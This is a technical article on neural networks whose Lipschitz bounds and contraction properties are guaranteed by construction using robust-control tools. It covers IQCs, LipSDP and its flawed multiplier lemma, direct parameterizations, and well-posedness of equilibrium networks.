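# Neural networks with Lipschitz and stability guarantees built in by control theory

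## Lipschitz bounds, contraction and the feedback view of a neural network

A neural network is a function whose adjustable numbers, called weights, are tuned during training to fit data. Training alone doesn't limit how strongly the output reacts to a small change in the input or, if the network has memory, ensure that its internal state settles down. Since 2020, researchers in robust control, the branch of engineering that designs feedback systems to tolerate disturbances and modelling errors, have built networks in which such limits hold by construction. The designer picks a bound, training adjusts a set of unconstrained numbers, and a fixed formula converts any values of those numbers into weights that respect the bound. Much of this work comes from Ian Manchester's group at the University of Sydney. In a survey, Manchester et al. attribute the models' expressive power to integral quadratic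 constraints, an analysis tool from robust control. They attribute the low computation needed to train the models to direct parameterizations, which let ordinary gradient descent run without side conditions.

### Lipschitz bounds

A function f has the Lipschitz bound γ if

|f(a) − f(b)| ≤ γ |a − b| for all inputs a and b,

where the bars denote Euclidean length. The smallest γ that works is the Lipschitz constant. If an image classifier has γ = 2 and someone alters the pixels by a total Euclidean length of 0.1, the vector of scores moves by at most 0.2, so an attacker who wants to flip a confident decision needs a correspondingly large alteration. Control engineers have a further reason to want the number. A network that steers a machine sits in a loop, where its output moves the machine, sensors measure the result, and the measurement returns as input. An error can grow on every trip round,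 and a known limit on the network's amplification is one way to exclude that.

Computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard even for an ordinary feedforward network, as Manchester, Revay and Wang (2021) note in *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning*. In practice, researchers bracket it between a certified bound, which is a proven upper limit, and an observed bound, which is the largest sensitivity that an attack or search has found and is therefore a lower limit.

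The cheapest certified bound multiplies the layers' spectral norms. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it lengthens any vector, and since common activation functions never enlarge a difference, the product is a valid bound. It can also be a poor one. Take two weight matrices, with a semicolon marking the start of a new row:

W₀ = [2 0; 0 0.5] and W₁ = [0.5 0; 0 2].

The matrices W₀ = diag(2, 0.5) and W₁ = diag(0.5, 2) each have spectral norm 2, so the product rule gives the Lipschitz bound γ = 4 for the network y = W₁ σ(W₀u), where σ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The true constant is 1, because the first output is 0.5·σ(2u₁) = σ(u₁) and the second is 2·σ(0.5u₂) = σ(u₂). The product rule overestimates the constant because it multiplies the largest stretch of each layer, even though the second layer shrinks the direction that the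 first one stretches. With ten copies of the pair in a row and a ReLU after every matrix, the constant is still 1, while the product of norms exceeds a million.

### The network as a feedback loop

Treating all the layers at once gives tighter bounds. The method predates its use on neural networks. Megretski and Rantzer's 1995 report *System Analysis via Integral Quadratic Constraints*, which preceded their much-cited 1997 journal article, splits a complicated system into two parts connected in a loop. One part is linear, and the other contains everything nonlinear, time-varying or uncertain. The report describes the second part only through quadratic inequalities that its input and output must satisfy.

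In a neural network the activations are the troublesome block. Stack the outputs of all neurons into one long vector w and their inputs into a vector v. The network becomes

v = D₁₁w + D₁₂u + b, w = σ(v), y = D₂₁w + c.

For two hidden layers with weights W₀ and W₁ and an output matrix W₂, the blocks are D₁₁ = [0 0; W₁ 0], D₁₂ = [W₀; 0] and D₂₁ = [0 W₂]. The zeros encode the order of the layers, because the first hidden layer depends only on the input u and the second only on the first. The linear map now contains all learned parameters, and the nonlinear part is fixed and identical for every neuron. The notation also allows nonzero entries on and above the diagonal of D₁₁. If all of these entries are nonzero, the neurons depend on one another in a loop and the network contains an equilibrium layer, whose well-posedness (the existence of exactly one solution w for every input) needs a proof.

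What do we know about a single neuron? ReLU, tanh and the other usual activations are slope-restricted, possibly after rescaling: between any two points their slope lies between 0 and 1. Feed a neuron two different inputs, and write Δv for the difference between them and Δw for the difference between the outputs. If Δv is not zero, then Δw = sΔv for some slope s between 0 and 1, and therefore

Δw (Δv − Δw) = s(1 − s)(Δv)² ≥ 0.

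If Δv is zero, so is Δw, and the inequality holds trivially. Each neuron obeys its own copy. Multiplying the copies by positive weights λᵢ and adding them gives

(Δv − Δw)ᵀ Λ Δw ≥ 0,

where the multiplier Λ is the diagonal matrix of the λᵢ. This holds for every choice of positive weights, and the choice matters a good deal. To certify a bound γ, it is enough to find a Λ for which

γ²|Δu|² − |Δy|² − 2(Δv − Δw)ᵀ Λ Δw ≥ 0

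for all vectors Δu and Δw. The biases have cancelled, so Δv and Δy are linear in Δu and Δw. On anything the real network does, the last term subtracts something non-negative, so the first two terms together cannot be negative, and the Lipschitz bound follows. Engineers call this step the S-procedure. It replaces a question about the network's actual behavior by one about a quadratic expression over all vectors, including combinations of Δu and Δw that no input could produce. Linear algebra can settle the second question, at the risk of some conservatism.

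For the two matrices above, setting λ₁ = 1/4, λ₂ = 4 and γ = 1 reduces the left side to (Δu₁ − ½Δw₁)² + (Δu₂ − 2Δw₂)², which is never negative, so the method certifies the exact Lipschitz constant. If the two weights must be equal, the best bound it can certify is γ = 2.125. This is still tighter than the product rule's bound of 4, but most of the accuracy comes from weighting the neurons separately.

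With the network's weights fixed, finding Λ and the smallest γ² is a semidefinite program (SDP), a convex optimization problem whose constraints are linear matrix inequalities (LMIs). An LMI requires a symmetric matrix that depends linearly on the unknowns to be positive definite. A symmetric matrix M is positive definite, written M ≻ 0, if zᵀMz > 0 for every nonzero vector z. The solutions of an LMI form a convex set, so the average of two solutions is also a solution. Reliable solvers exist for SDPs. If the network's weights are unknown too, products such as ΛD₁₁ appear and the problem is no longer linear. The usual remedy is to treat each product as a single unknown and divide by Λ afterwards to recover the weights.

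The block matrix [X Y; Yᵀ Z] is positive definite exactly when X ≻ 0 and the Schur complement Z − YᵀX⁻¹Y ≻ 0. Nearly every later proof uses this equivalence, which lets one replace an inequality that has a quadratic term with a larger inequality without one.

### Systems with memory

A controller or a simulator usually has to remember something. A state-space model carries the memory in a state vector x:

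xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ), yₜ = g(xₜ, uₜ).

Such a model is contracting if any two state trajectories x and x′ under the same input sequence approach each other exponentially fast. In formulas, there are an overshoot β > 0 and a rate α with 0 ≤ α < 1 such that

|xₜ − x′ₜ| ≤ β αᵗ |x₀ − x′₀| at every time t.

With β = 3 and α = 0.9, the gap may triple at first, but from step 55 on it stays below one percent of its initial size. The usual reference for contraction analysis is Lohmiller and Slotine's 1998 article. Their test uses a contraction metric, a measure of distance under which neighboring states move closer together. For most of the models here, the metric can be a constant matrix P ≻ 0 for which ΔxᵀPΔx decreases at each step.

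In classical stability theory, stability more often means that the state returns to one particular rest point. This property and contraction coincide in a linear system xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ, because the difference of two solutions under the same input obeys Δxₜ₊₁ = AΔxₜ, the equation of the system without input. In nonlinear systems they can differ. Manchester and colleagues give the example of a recurrent network with sigmoid activations. The bounded activations keep its state within a bounded region, but inside that region the state can behave chaotically, with neighboring trajectories separating rapidly. Contraction excludes this behavior for every input sequence. A learned model needs this guarantee because users rarely know its initial state and will run it on inputs absent from the training data. Barbara, Wang and colleagues (2025) make the same case in *React to Surprises* for learned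 controllers, which have to work across a wide range of operating conditions and not just near one known equilibrium.

Input-output measures show the same divide. Write ‖u‖ for the square root of the sum of |uₜ|² up to some final time T; engineers call its square the energy of the signal. A system has ℓ2 gain at most γ if

‖y‖ ≤ γ‖u‖ + κ(x₀) for every T,

where κ is a non-negative allowance for the initial state. A Lipschitz bound for a system puts differences in place of the signals themselves: ‖Δy‖ ≤ γ‖Δu‖ + κ(x₀, x′₀), and the allowance vanishes when the initial states agree. The memoryless map y = u·sin(u) shows how far apart these can be. Since |y| ≤ |u|, its gain is 1. At u = 100π, however, its slope is 100π, so it magnifies a tiny disturbance there about 314 times, and further out the slope grows without limit. Control theorists saw the distinction early. Zames (1966), in *On the input-output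 stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one*, set out to derive conditions for both the boundedness and the continuity of feedback systems. According to Fromion and Scorletti, in *Connecting nonlinear incremental Lyapunov stability with the linearizations Lyapunov stability* (2005), most later results in that tradition secured only boundedness.

An incremental integral quadratic constraint (incremental IQC) generalizes the Lipschitz bound. Three matrices define it, Q, S and R, with −Q positive semidefinite (zᵀQz is never positive). Any two trajectories of the system must satisfy

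Σ (ΔyₜᵀQΔyₜ + 2ΔuₜᵀSΔyₜ + ΔuₜᵀRΔuₜ) ≥ −d(x₀, x′₀) for every T,

with an allowance d that is zero for equal initial states. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, single out these cases, stated here for equal initial states:

| Property | Q | S | R | Resulting inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz bound γ | −(1/γ)I | 0 | γI | ‖Δy‖ ≤ γ‖Δu‖ |
| Incremental input passivity, ν ≥ 0 | 0 | I | −2νI | Σ ΔyₜᵀΔuₜ ≥ ν‖Δu‖² |
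| Incremental strict output passivity, ρ > 0 | −2ρI | I | 0 | Σ ΔyₜᵀΔuₜ ≥ ρ‖Δy‖² |

Passivity roughly means that, on balance, changes in the output point in the same direction as the input changes that cause them. Roboticists use passivity to keep a robot stable while it touches its surroundings. A single neuron's slope inequality is the last row of the table with ρ = 1.

Constraints of this kind are useful because they survive when systems are joined together. Suppose two systems with Lipschitz bounds γ₁ and γ₂ form a loop, and an outside signal e enters at the input of the first. Compare two runs that start from the same states. The change in the first system's input is at most the outside change plus whatever comes back round the loop, so ‖Δu₁‖ ≤ ‖Δe‖ + γ₁γ₂‖Δu₁‖. If γ₁γ₂ < 1, this rearranges to

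‖Δu₁‖ ≤ ‖Δe‖ / (1 − γ₁γ₂).

This is the small-gain condition. A loop of two stable systems is stable if the product of their gains is below one. With plain ℓ2 gains, the same argument bounds the signals instead of the differences between them.

The small-gain condition is simple but often far too strict. Megretski and Rantzer work through a loop in which a controller of gain k drives a third-order linear plant (the system under control) through an actuator that saturates, meaning that its output stops growing beyond a limit. The small-gain condition guarantees stability only for k below about 1.37, because it uses only the fact that the saturation has a gain of one. Describing the saturation more fully proves the same loop stable for larger k. When the loop has no delay, adding the fact that the saturated signal w always lies between zero and the commanded signal v, written w(v − w) ≥ 0,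 raises the limit to about 8.12. This inequality has the same form as the neuron's slope inequality, but applies to the signals themselves instead of differences between them. A further constraint, due to Popov, raises the limit to 8.90, and one that Zames and Falb derived from the saturation curve being odd and never decreasing proves the undelayed loop stable for every positive k.

### Convex, direct and complete parameterizations

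Searching only among models that pass a stability check, rather than checking a finished model, is awkward even for linear systems because the set of stable matrices is not convex. The system xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ is stable if every eigenvalue of A has magnitude below one. The matrices [0.5 2; 0 0] and [0 0; 2 0.5] both meet this condition, with largest eigenvalue 0.5, but their average has an eigenvalue of 1.25 and is unstable.

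Manchester and colleagues get round this by writing the model redundantly as Exₜ₊₁ = Fxₜ, so that A = E⁻¹F, and requiring

M = [E+Eᵀ−P −F; −Fᵀ P] ≻ 0.

This condition forces stability. Let Δ be the difference of two states and Δ₊ the difference one step later. The quadratic form of M at the stacked vector (Δ₊, Δ) is 2Δ₊ᵀ(EΔ₊ − FΔ) − Δ₊ᵀPΔ₊ + ΔᵀPΔ. The first term is zero on every trajectory and M is positive definite, so ΔᵀPΔ must shrink at each step. Every stable system also satisfies the condition for some E, F and P. If A is stable, a classical result of Lyapunov theory gives some P ≻ 0 with P − AᵀPA ≻ 0. Setting E = P and F = PA makes P − AᵀPA the Schur complement of M, so M is positive definite.

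The triples (E, F, P) that satisfy the LMI form a convex set, so this is a convex parameterization. Training still has to keep the parameters inside that set, and the solvers that can enforce an LMI at every step become slow for large models.

A direct parameterization is a smooth map from unconstrained real parameters to weights that always satisfy the inequality. For the linear system, let V be any square matrix of twice the state dimension, and let S be any skew-symmetric matrix (one with Sᵀ = −S). The matrix H = VVᵀ + εI, with a small ε > 0, is positive definite for every V. Splitting H into four equal blocks and setting P = H₂₂, F = −H₁₂ and E = ½(H₁₁ + H₂₂ + S) makes M equal to H, so the system is stable for every V and S. The map also reaches every stable A, because scaling E, F and P by a large enough common factor makes any valid M satisfy M ⪰ εI without changing A.

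A direct parameterization is complete if it reaches every set of weights that satisfies its inequality. Revay and colleagues call a parameterization direct if its parameters are unconstrained, whereas Barbara and colleagues also require it to be surjective, and therefore complete.

This parameterization is redundant, since with n states, V and S contain roughly 4.5n² free parameters to describe the n² entries of A. It also makes the training problem nonconvex in V, a minor drawback when the model is a neural network, whose training is nonconvex anyway. However, standard methods such as stochastic gradient descent apply unchanged, and the guarantee holds at the random starting point and after every update, whether or not training succeeds.

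## 2019–2020: From checking a Lipschitz bound to training under one

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced LipSDP, which combines the slope inequalities of all neurons into one SDP to compute a certified bound on the Lipschitz constant of a trained feedforward network. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard, a result that Wang and Manchester (2023), in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, credit to Virmaux and Scaman (2018). They still described the SDP bounds as the most accurate ones computable in polynomial time. LipSDP only checks a network after training, but by October 2020 researchers had found ways to train under the same condition, first with computationally demanding constrained optimization and then without constraints.

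### The matrix behind the test

Take a network with two hidden layers, weights W₀ and W₁, and output matrix W₂. In Wang and Manchester's notation, the test looks for positive diagonal matrices Λ₀ and Λ₁, with one entry per neuron, that make this matrix positive semidefinite:

```
      [  γI       −W₀ᵀΛ₀     0         0    ]
H  =  [ −Λ₀W₀      2Λ₀      −W₁ᵀΛ₁     0    ]
      [  0        −Λ₁W₁      2Λ₁      −W₂ᵀ  ]
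      [  0         0        −W₂        γI   ]
```

Each layer interacts only with its neighbors, so the matrix is block-tridiagonal, with nonzero blocks only on the diagonal and directly beside it. Adding layers makes the band of nonzero blocks longer but not wider.

To see why H ⪰ 0 gives the bound, compare two inputs that differ by Δu. The inputs of the hidden layers then differ by Δv₁ = W₀Δu and Δv₂ = W₁Δw₁, where Δw₁ and Δw₂ are the differences in the layers' outputs, and the network's output differs by Δy = W₂Δw₂. Evaluating the quadratic form of H at the stacked vector (Δu, Δw₁, Δw₂, Δy/γ) gives

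γ|Δu|² − |Δy|²/γ − 2(Δv₁ − Δw₁)ᵀΛ₀Δw₁ − 2(Δv₂ − Δw₂)ᵀΛ₁Δw₂ ≥ 0.

This is the S-procedure inequality from the previous section, apart from a division by γ and a rescaling of the multipliers. The bound |Δy| ≤ γ|Δu| follows in the same way.

If a classifier's highest score exceeds the second highest by m, a Lipschitz bound of γ guarantees that no change to the input shorter than m/(√2·γ) can alter the predicted class.

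Fazlyab and colleagues offered three versions of the test. LipSDP-Neuron gives every neuron its own multiplier, as above. LipSDP-Layer uses one multiplier per layer, which is faster but looser, as the two-matrix example in the previous section showed. LipSDP-Network adds a multiplier for every pair of neurons.

Computation time limits all three. On a 9-core processor, LipSDP-Neuron took about 5 seconds for a single hidden layer of 500 neurons and 735 seconds for one of 3,000, so six times as many neurons took about 140 times as long. For very deep networks, the team bounded blocks of five layers separately and multiplied the results. This took about 12 minutes for 500 layers of 100 neurons, but using the product rule between blocks made the bound looser again. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) later used the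 sparsity of the problem to replace the one large constraint with an equivalent set of smaller ones.

### The mistaken multiplier

LipSDP-Network, supposedly the most accurate version, rests on a false lemma. Its extra multipliers assume that any two neurons i and j satisfy

(Δwᵢ − Δwⱼ)·((Δvᵢ − Δvⱼ) − (Δwᵢ − Δwⱼ)) ≥ 0.

All neurons share one activation function, so within a single run vᵢ and vⱼ correspond to two points on the same curve, and the slope between them lies between 0 and 1. The lemma applies this fact to the differences between two runs, where it no longer holds.

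Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, gave a counterexample with two tanh neurons:

v₁ = −x − 1, v₂ = −x + 1, y = tanh(v₂) − tanh(v₁) − 0.5.

This small network approximates the cosine between −π/2 and π/2, and its slope reaches about 0.93 in magnitude. Changing the network's input by Δx changes both neurons' inputs by −Δx, so Δv₁ − Δv₂ = 0 and the supposed inequality becomes −(Δw₁ − Δw₂)² ≥ 0. This can hold only if Δw₁ = Δw₂, which would mean the output never changes. LipSDP-Network therefore accepts every positive γ, however small, as a Lipschitz bound, even though the function is not constant.

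The biases explain the failure. At x = 1 the first neuron's input is −2, on the flat part of the tanh curve, while the second neuron's input is 0, where the curve is steepest, so the same small step moves the second output far more. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2020) make the general point in *Lipschitz-Bounded Equilibrium Networks* that the increment of neuron i for a step δ, σ(vᵢ + δ) − σ(vᵢ), depends on the starting point vᵢ, which usually differs from neuron to neuron. The 2019 proof relied on the increments being the same function of δ, which using the same activation for every neuron does not guarantee.

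The error doesn't affect LipSDP-Neuron or LipSDP-Layer, since both use diagonal multipliers. These were the versions that Fazlyab and colleagues compared with rival methods on networks trained to recognize handwritten digits. The error undermines their remark that the full test gives bounds almost equal to a simple lower bound, because an invalid upper bound can look tight merely by being too low. Control theorists had devised the richer multipliers for a different problem, the stability of systems with repeated nonlinearities. Revay and colleagues wrote in their 2021 work on recurrent equilibrium networks that such multipliers are still usable when the aim is only to show that signals stay bounded. A 2026 review, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, still presents the test with the 2019 multipliers. Restricting them to diagonal matrices when implementing the formula avoids the error.

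### Why training is harder than checking

The search for Λ and γ is convex only when the weights are fixed. In training, the weights are also unknown, so Λ₀W₀ and Λ₁W₁ are products of unknowns.

A network with one neuron, y = w₁σ(w₀u) with σ the ReLU, shows both the difficulty and the remedy. Its Lipschitz constant is |w₀w₁|. For γ = 1, the pairs (w₀, w₁) = (4, ¼) and (¼, 4) are both allowed, but their average (2.125, 2.125) has a constant of about 4.5. Now treat the product ŵ₀ = λw₀ as an unknown in its own right. The condition H ⪰ 0 reduces to

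ŵ₀² + w₁² ≤ 2γλ,

which describes a convex set of triples (λ, ŵ₀, w₁) for a fixed γ. The two networks correspond to the triples (1/16, ¼, ¼) and (16, 4, 4). Their average satisfies the condition, and dividing its ŵ₀ by its λ gives w₀ ≈ 0.26 with w₁ = 2.125, a network whose constant is about 0.56.

The same method works for larger networks. Using Ŵₖ = ΛₖWₖ as the unknowns for the hidden layers makes the constraint convex, although the training loss is still nonconvex.

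### Projections and barriers

Pauli and colleagues avoided the products in another way, by holding Λ fixed. They suggested taking Λ from a LipSDP run on an ordinarily trained network. A Schur complement then makes the condition linear in the weights and γ². However, a poorly chosen Λ makes the bound needlessly conservative.

They then trained with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which splits a problem into easier parts and pushes their solutions to match. The method keeps two copies of the weights. Gradient descent fits the first copy to the data, while an SDP solver chooses the second so that it satisfies the matrix inequality and stays near the first. A final step updates the penalty on any difference between the copies before the cycle repeats. If the designer fixes γ in advance, the SDP step is in effect a projection onto the set of permitted weights, and the second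 copy satisfies the bound throughout training. In the experiments, the team instead let the solver minimize the bound along with the loss.

| Task | Training | Test accuracy | Certified bound | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D toy problem, two layers of 10 neurons | ordinary | 88.66% | 242 | 12.6 s |
| | penalty on squared weights | 86.10% | 69.5 | 16.9 s |
| | ADMM | 90.56% | 67.2 | 531 s |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), 50 neurons | ordinary | 96.65% | 96.6 | 56.4 s |
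| | penalty on squared weights | 90.58% | 9.49 | 57.4 s |
| | ADMM | 96.45% | 8.74 | 2,566 s |

On the digits, ADMM cut the certified bound by a factor of eleven with almost no loss of accuracy, whereas the ordinary weight penalty lowered accuracy by six percentage points for a similar bound. Training took 42 times as long on the toy problem and 45 times as long on the digits, which the equilibrium-network paper rounds to "almost 50 times". ADMM had to repeat both the gradient step and the SDP step, and the gradient step took longer at these sizes, so the SDP solver was only part of the cause. But the SDP step grew from 0.63 seconds on the toy problem to 111 seconds on the digits, even after a pooling layer shrank the images to 14 by 14 pixels.

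ADMM also has no convergence proof here, because the loss is nonconvex. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) still uses this approach, alternating between gradient training and an SDP solver. Its method also has no guarantee of global convergence, and the paper says that large networks may need further approximation or decomposition.

Revay, Wang and Manchester (2020), in *A Convex Parameterization of Robust Recurrent Neural Networks*, adopted the change of variables and applied it to models with memory. They combined it with the redundant form Exₜ₊₁ = Fxₜ + … from the previous section, which makes the constraint jointly convex in the model, the contraction metric and the multipliers. To stay inside the feasible set, they minimized

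prediction error − α log det M − α Σ log λᵢ,

where M is the matrix that must remain positive definite. As M approaches the edge of the feasible set, its determinant tends to zero and the second term grows without limit, forming a barrier. A single gradient step could still jump across it, so a line search shortened any step that left the set. The team lowered α by stages until the barrier hardly affected the fit.

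They tested the method on simulated data from four masses joined by nonlinear springs, using models with only ten states. One pass through the training data took 37.6 seconds for the contracting model, compared with 18.7 for an LSTM (a standard recurrent network with gates) and 10.1 for a plain recurrent network. But the contracting model predicted better than all the other models at every input strength tested, and its error grew much more slowly than the LSTM's or the plain network's as input strength moved away from the training level.

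Neither method scaled to large networks. Wang and Manchester put the bottleneck at around 1,000 neurons, and the equilibrium-network paper reported that barriers and projections were already a major burden at 100 or fewer. These sizes are far below what LipSDP can check, because checking a network requires solving only one SDP, while training must handle the matrix inequality repeatedly.

### Removing the constraint

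As with the linear systems in the previous section, the solution was to compute the weights from a matrix XᵀX + εI, which is positive definite for every X.

The one-neuron network again shows the mechanism. By the Schur complement, the strict version of its condition is 2λ − (ŵ₀² + w₁²)/γ > 0. Let x, ŵ₀ and w₁ be free numbers, set the left side equal to x² + ε, and solve for λ:

λ = ½(x² + ε + (ŵ₀² + w₁²)/γ), w₀ = ŵ₀/λ.

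The resulting Lipschitz constant is

|w₀w₁| = 2|ŵ₀w₁| / (x² + ε + (ŵ₀² + w₁²)/γ) < γ,

because 2|ŵ₀w₁| never exceeds ŵ₀² + w₁². Gradient descent can move the three free numbers anywhere without breaking the bound, and needs neither a solver nor a line search.

The equilibrium-network paper was the first to apply this idea to the SDP-based Lipschitz condition, and Revay and colleagues extended it to dynamical models in 2021. The idea is easiest to apply when the required matrix is dense, because the weights can then be obtained directly from its blocks. The matrix H of a deep feedforward network has prescribed zeros and diagonal blocks. XᵀX generally lacks this pattern, and a factorization that respects it appeared only in 2023.

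Revay and colleagues trace the idea to a method that Burer and Monteiro published in 2003 for large SDPs. That method also replaces an unknown positive semidefinite matrix with a product VVᵀ and optimizes over V. But an SDP usually imposes linear equations on the matrix entries as well. Substituting VVᵀ makes those equations nonlinear in V, and the algorithm must still enforce them. In the network problem, the equations only define the weights in terms of the matrix, so solving them for the weights leaves no constraint to enforce. Training under a bound was no longer much slower than training without one. On the handwritten digits, an equilibrium network with a prescribed bound of 5 took 14.8 seconds per epoch, against 16.1 seconds for an unconstrained one.

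## 2020: Equilibrium networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound

A direct parameterization is simplest when no entry of the weight matrix has to be zero. Equilibrium networks have this freedom. They compute their output y from an input x by solving an equation for the neuron outputs z:

z = σ(Wz + Ux + b), y = W_o z + b_y.

In the feedback notation of the first section, W is D₁₁, U is D₁₂ and W_o is D₂₁. Here x is the input instead of a state.

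Winston and Kolter derive this equation in *Monotone operator equilibrium networks* (2020) by repeatedly applying one layer to its own output, feeding in x each time. If the values converge, they converge to a solution, so the network behaves like an infinitely deep one whose layers share the same weights.

An ordinary multilayer network is the special case where W has nonzero blocks only directly below its diagonal, as in the first section, so one can evaluate the layers in order. Nonzero blocks further down add connections that skip layers. If W also has nonzero entries on or above the diagonal, a solution may not exist.

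The equation for a single ReLU neuron, z = max(0, wz + b), can have two solutions, one or none, depending on w and b. When w = 2 and b = −1, both z = 0 and z = 1 are solutions. When w = 2 and b = 1, there is no solution, because 2z + 1 is larger than z for every z ≥ 0. When w < 1, there is exactly one solution for every b, which is b/(1 − w) if b is positive and 0 otherwise.

### A condition for exactly one solution

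Winston and Kolter guaranteed well-posedness by requiring 2I − W − Wᵀ ≻ 0. In the equilibrium-network paper, Revay and colleagues relaxed this to

2Λ − ΛW − WᵀΛ ≻ 0 for some positive diagonal matrix Λ.

For a single neuron, both conditions reduce to w < 1. They differ from two neurons on. Take

W = [0 W₁₂; 0 W₂₂].

The older condition requires W₁₂² < 4(1 − W₂₂), which confines the two weights to the inside of a parabola. With Λ = diag(1, α), the new one requires W₂₂ < 1 and W₁₂² < 4α(1 − W₂₂). A large enough α satisfies the second inequality for any W₁₂, so only W₂₂ < 1 remains. For W₁₂ = 10 and W₂₂ = 0.5, the older condition fails, while any α above 50 satisfies the new one. The size of W₁₂ cannot affect whether a solution exists, because the second neuron depends only on itself and the first only uses the second's output. For ReLU neurons, W₂₂ < 1 is also necessary.

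The same weighting allows every feedforward network. For two hidden layers connected by a weight matrix W₁, the condition always holds if the second layer's multiplier is small enough, whereas with Λ = I it holds only if the spectral norm of W₁ is below 2.

Uniqueness takes two lines. Suppose z and z′ both solve the equation for the same x. Their difference Δz and the difference Δv = WΔz of the neurons' inputs obey the slope inequality (Δv − Δz)ᵀΛΔz ≥ 0. But

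2(Δv − Δz)ᵀΛΔz = −Δzᵀ(2Λ − ΛW − WᵀΛ)Δz,

which is negative unless Δz = 0.

### Why a solution exists

The existence proof uses another description of activation functions. Revay and colleagues show that σ has slopes between 0 and 1 exactly when some convex function f makes σ(v) the number z that minimizes ½(z − v)² + f(z). For ReLU, f is zero for z ≥ 0 and infinite for z < 0, so the minimizer is the non-negative number nearest to v. At the minimum, v − z = f′(z), where any slope between the left and right derivatives will do if f has a kink. Inserting v = Wz + Ux + b and multiplying the equation of neuron i by λᵢ gives

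Λ(I − W)z − Λ(Ux + b) + g = 0, with gᵢ = λᵢ f′(zᵢ).

If ΛW is symmetric, the left side is the gradient of

J(z) = ½zᵀΛ(I − W)z − (Ux + b)ᵀΛz + Σ λᵢ f(zᵢ).

The well-posedness condition makes J strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward at least as fast as some fixed parabola in every direction. J therefore has exactly one minimizer, which is the solution.

Revay and colleagues state this result for every W that meets the condition, but it fails when ΛW is not symmetric, because the gradient of a quadratic form depends only on the symmetric part of its matrix. For example, for two ReLU neurons with W = [0 −1; 1 0], Ux + b = (1, 0) and Λ = I, the equation has the solution z = (½, ½), but J has its minimum at (1, 0).

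A different argument, based on monotone operators, covers the general case. Consider the damped iteration

z⁺ = σ_α((1 − α)z + α(Wz + Ux + b)),

where σ_α(v) minimizes ½(z − v)² + αf(z). For ReLU, σ_α is ReLU itself. A point that this step leaves unchanged solves the original equation, whatever the value of α > 0. Measure squared length by ΔzᵀΛΔz. The well-posedness condition then supplies a number m > 0 with ΔzᵀΛ(I − W)Δz ≥ m ΔzᵀΛΔz, and I − W lengthens vectors by at most some factor L. Because σ_α acts on each neuron separately and never enlarges a difference, one step multiplies the squared distance between two points by at most 1 − 2αm + α²L². This factor is below one for 0 < α < 2m/L², so the iteration converges to a single point from any start. Winston and Kolter use this iteration with Λ = I.

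Revay and colleagues also offered a second proof, through the differential equation

dv/dt = −v + Wσ(v) + Ux + b.

When v stops changing, z = σ(v) solves the equilibrium equation. A contracting system with constant input has exactly one rest point, so it is enough to find a constant metric P under which all trajectories approach each other. The paper concluded that such a P exists whenever the well-posedness condition holds.

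*RNNs of RNNs* (Kozachkov, Ennis and Slotine, 2021) disproved this with the counterexample W = [0 −2; 2 0]. The condition holds with Λ = I, since 2I − W − Wᵀ = 2I. With P = [a m; m b], contraction requires ab − b² − m² > 0, and therefore a > b, when the first neuron has slope 1 and the second has slope 0. It requires b > a when the slopes are swapped, so no single P works for both cases. The 2020 proof wrongly dropped an imaginary term proportional to ΛW − WᵀΛ. That term vanishes when ΛW is symmetric, so both of the 2020 paper's existence proofs are valid in that case but not otherwise.

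The damped iteration still establishes well-posedness. Kozachkov and colleagues also cite a 1992 result by Matsuoka that the differential equation still converges to its unique rest point under constant input if 2I − W − Wᵀ ≻ 0. The 2020 paper made a broader claim, that every well-posed equilibrium network corresponds to a contracting differential equation even when the input varies over time. That claim no longer stands, though Kozachkov and colleagues left open whether a metric that changes with the state could restore it.

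### Adding the Lipschitz bound

To guarantee a chosen bound γ, Revay and colleagues strengthen the condition to

2Λ − ΛW − WᵀΛ − (1/γ)W_oᵀW_o − (1/γ)ΛUUᵀΛ ≻ 0.

Call the matrix on the left M. For two inputs that differ by Δx, we have Δv = WΔz + UΔx and Δy = W_oΔz. Substituting these and completing the square gives

γ|Δx|² − |Δy|²/γ − 2(Δv − Δz)ᵀΛΔz = γ|Δx − UᵀΛΔz/γ|² + ΔzᵀMΔz ≥ 0.

By the slope inequality, |Δy| ≤ γ|Δx| follows as before.

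For a feedforward network, this condition is the strict form of the LipSDP-Neuron test, because eliminating the first and last blocks of the previous section's matrix H by a Schur complement gives M. Like that test, it needs a diagonal Λ because of the error in the richer 2019 multipliers. Every well-posed network has a finite Lipschitz bound, since the two terms with 1/γ become negligible when γ is large.

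### Weights from free numbers

For well-posedness alone, the direct parameterization is

W = I − Ψ(VᵀV + εI + S), with Ψ = diag(e^d).

The free parameters are a square matrix V, a vector d and a skew-symmetric matrix S, and ε is a small positive constant. Setting Λ = Ψ⁻¹ turns 2Λ − ΛW − WᵀΛ into 2(VᵀV + εI), because S cancels against its transpose. The result is positive definite for every choice of parameters. With d = 0, the formula is Winston and Kolter's parameterization, so the extra flexibility requires one more parameter per neuron.

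To prescribe γ as well, the designer leaves U and W_o free and computes

W = I − Ψ( W_oᵀW_o/(2γ) + Ψ⁻¹UUᵀΨ⁻¹/(2γ) + VᵀV + εI + S ).

The two new terms cancel those in the stronger condition, and M again equals 2(VᵀV + εI).

For example, a single neuron with input and output weights of 10 would amplify a change a hundredfold without feedback. With γ = 1, Ψ = 1, V = 0 and ε ignored, the formula sets W = 1 − 50 − 50 = −99. When the ReLU is active, this feedback divides the amplification by 1 − W = 100, leaving a gain of exactly 1. Training can therefore choose any input and output weights, because the formula adds enough negative feedback to respect the bound.

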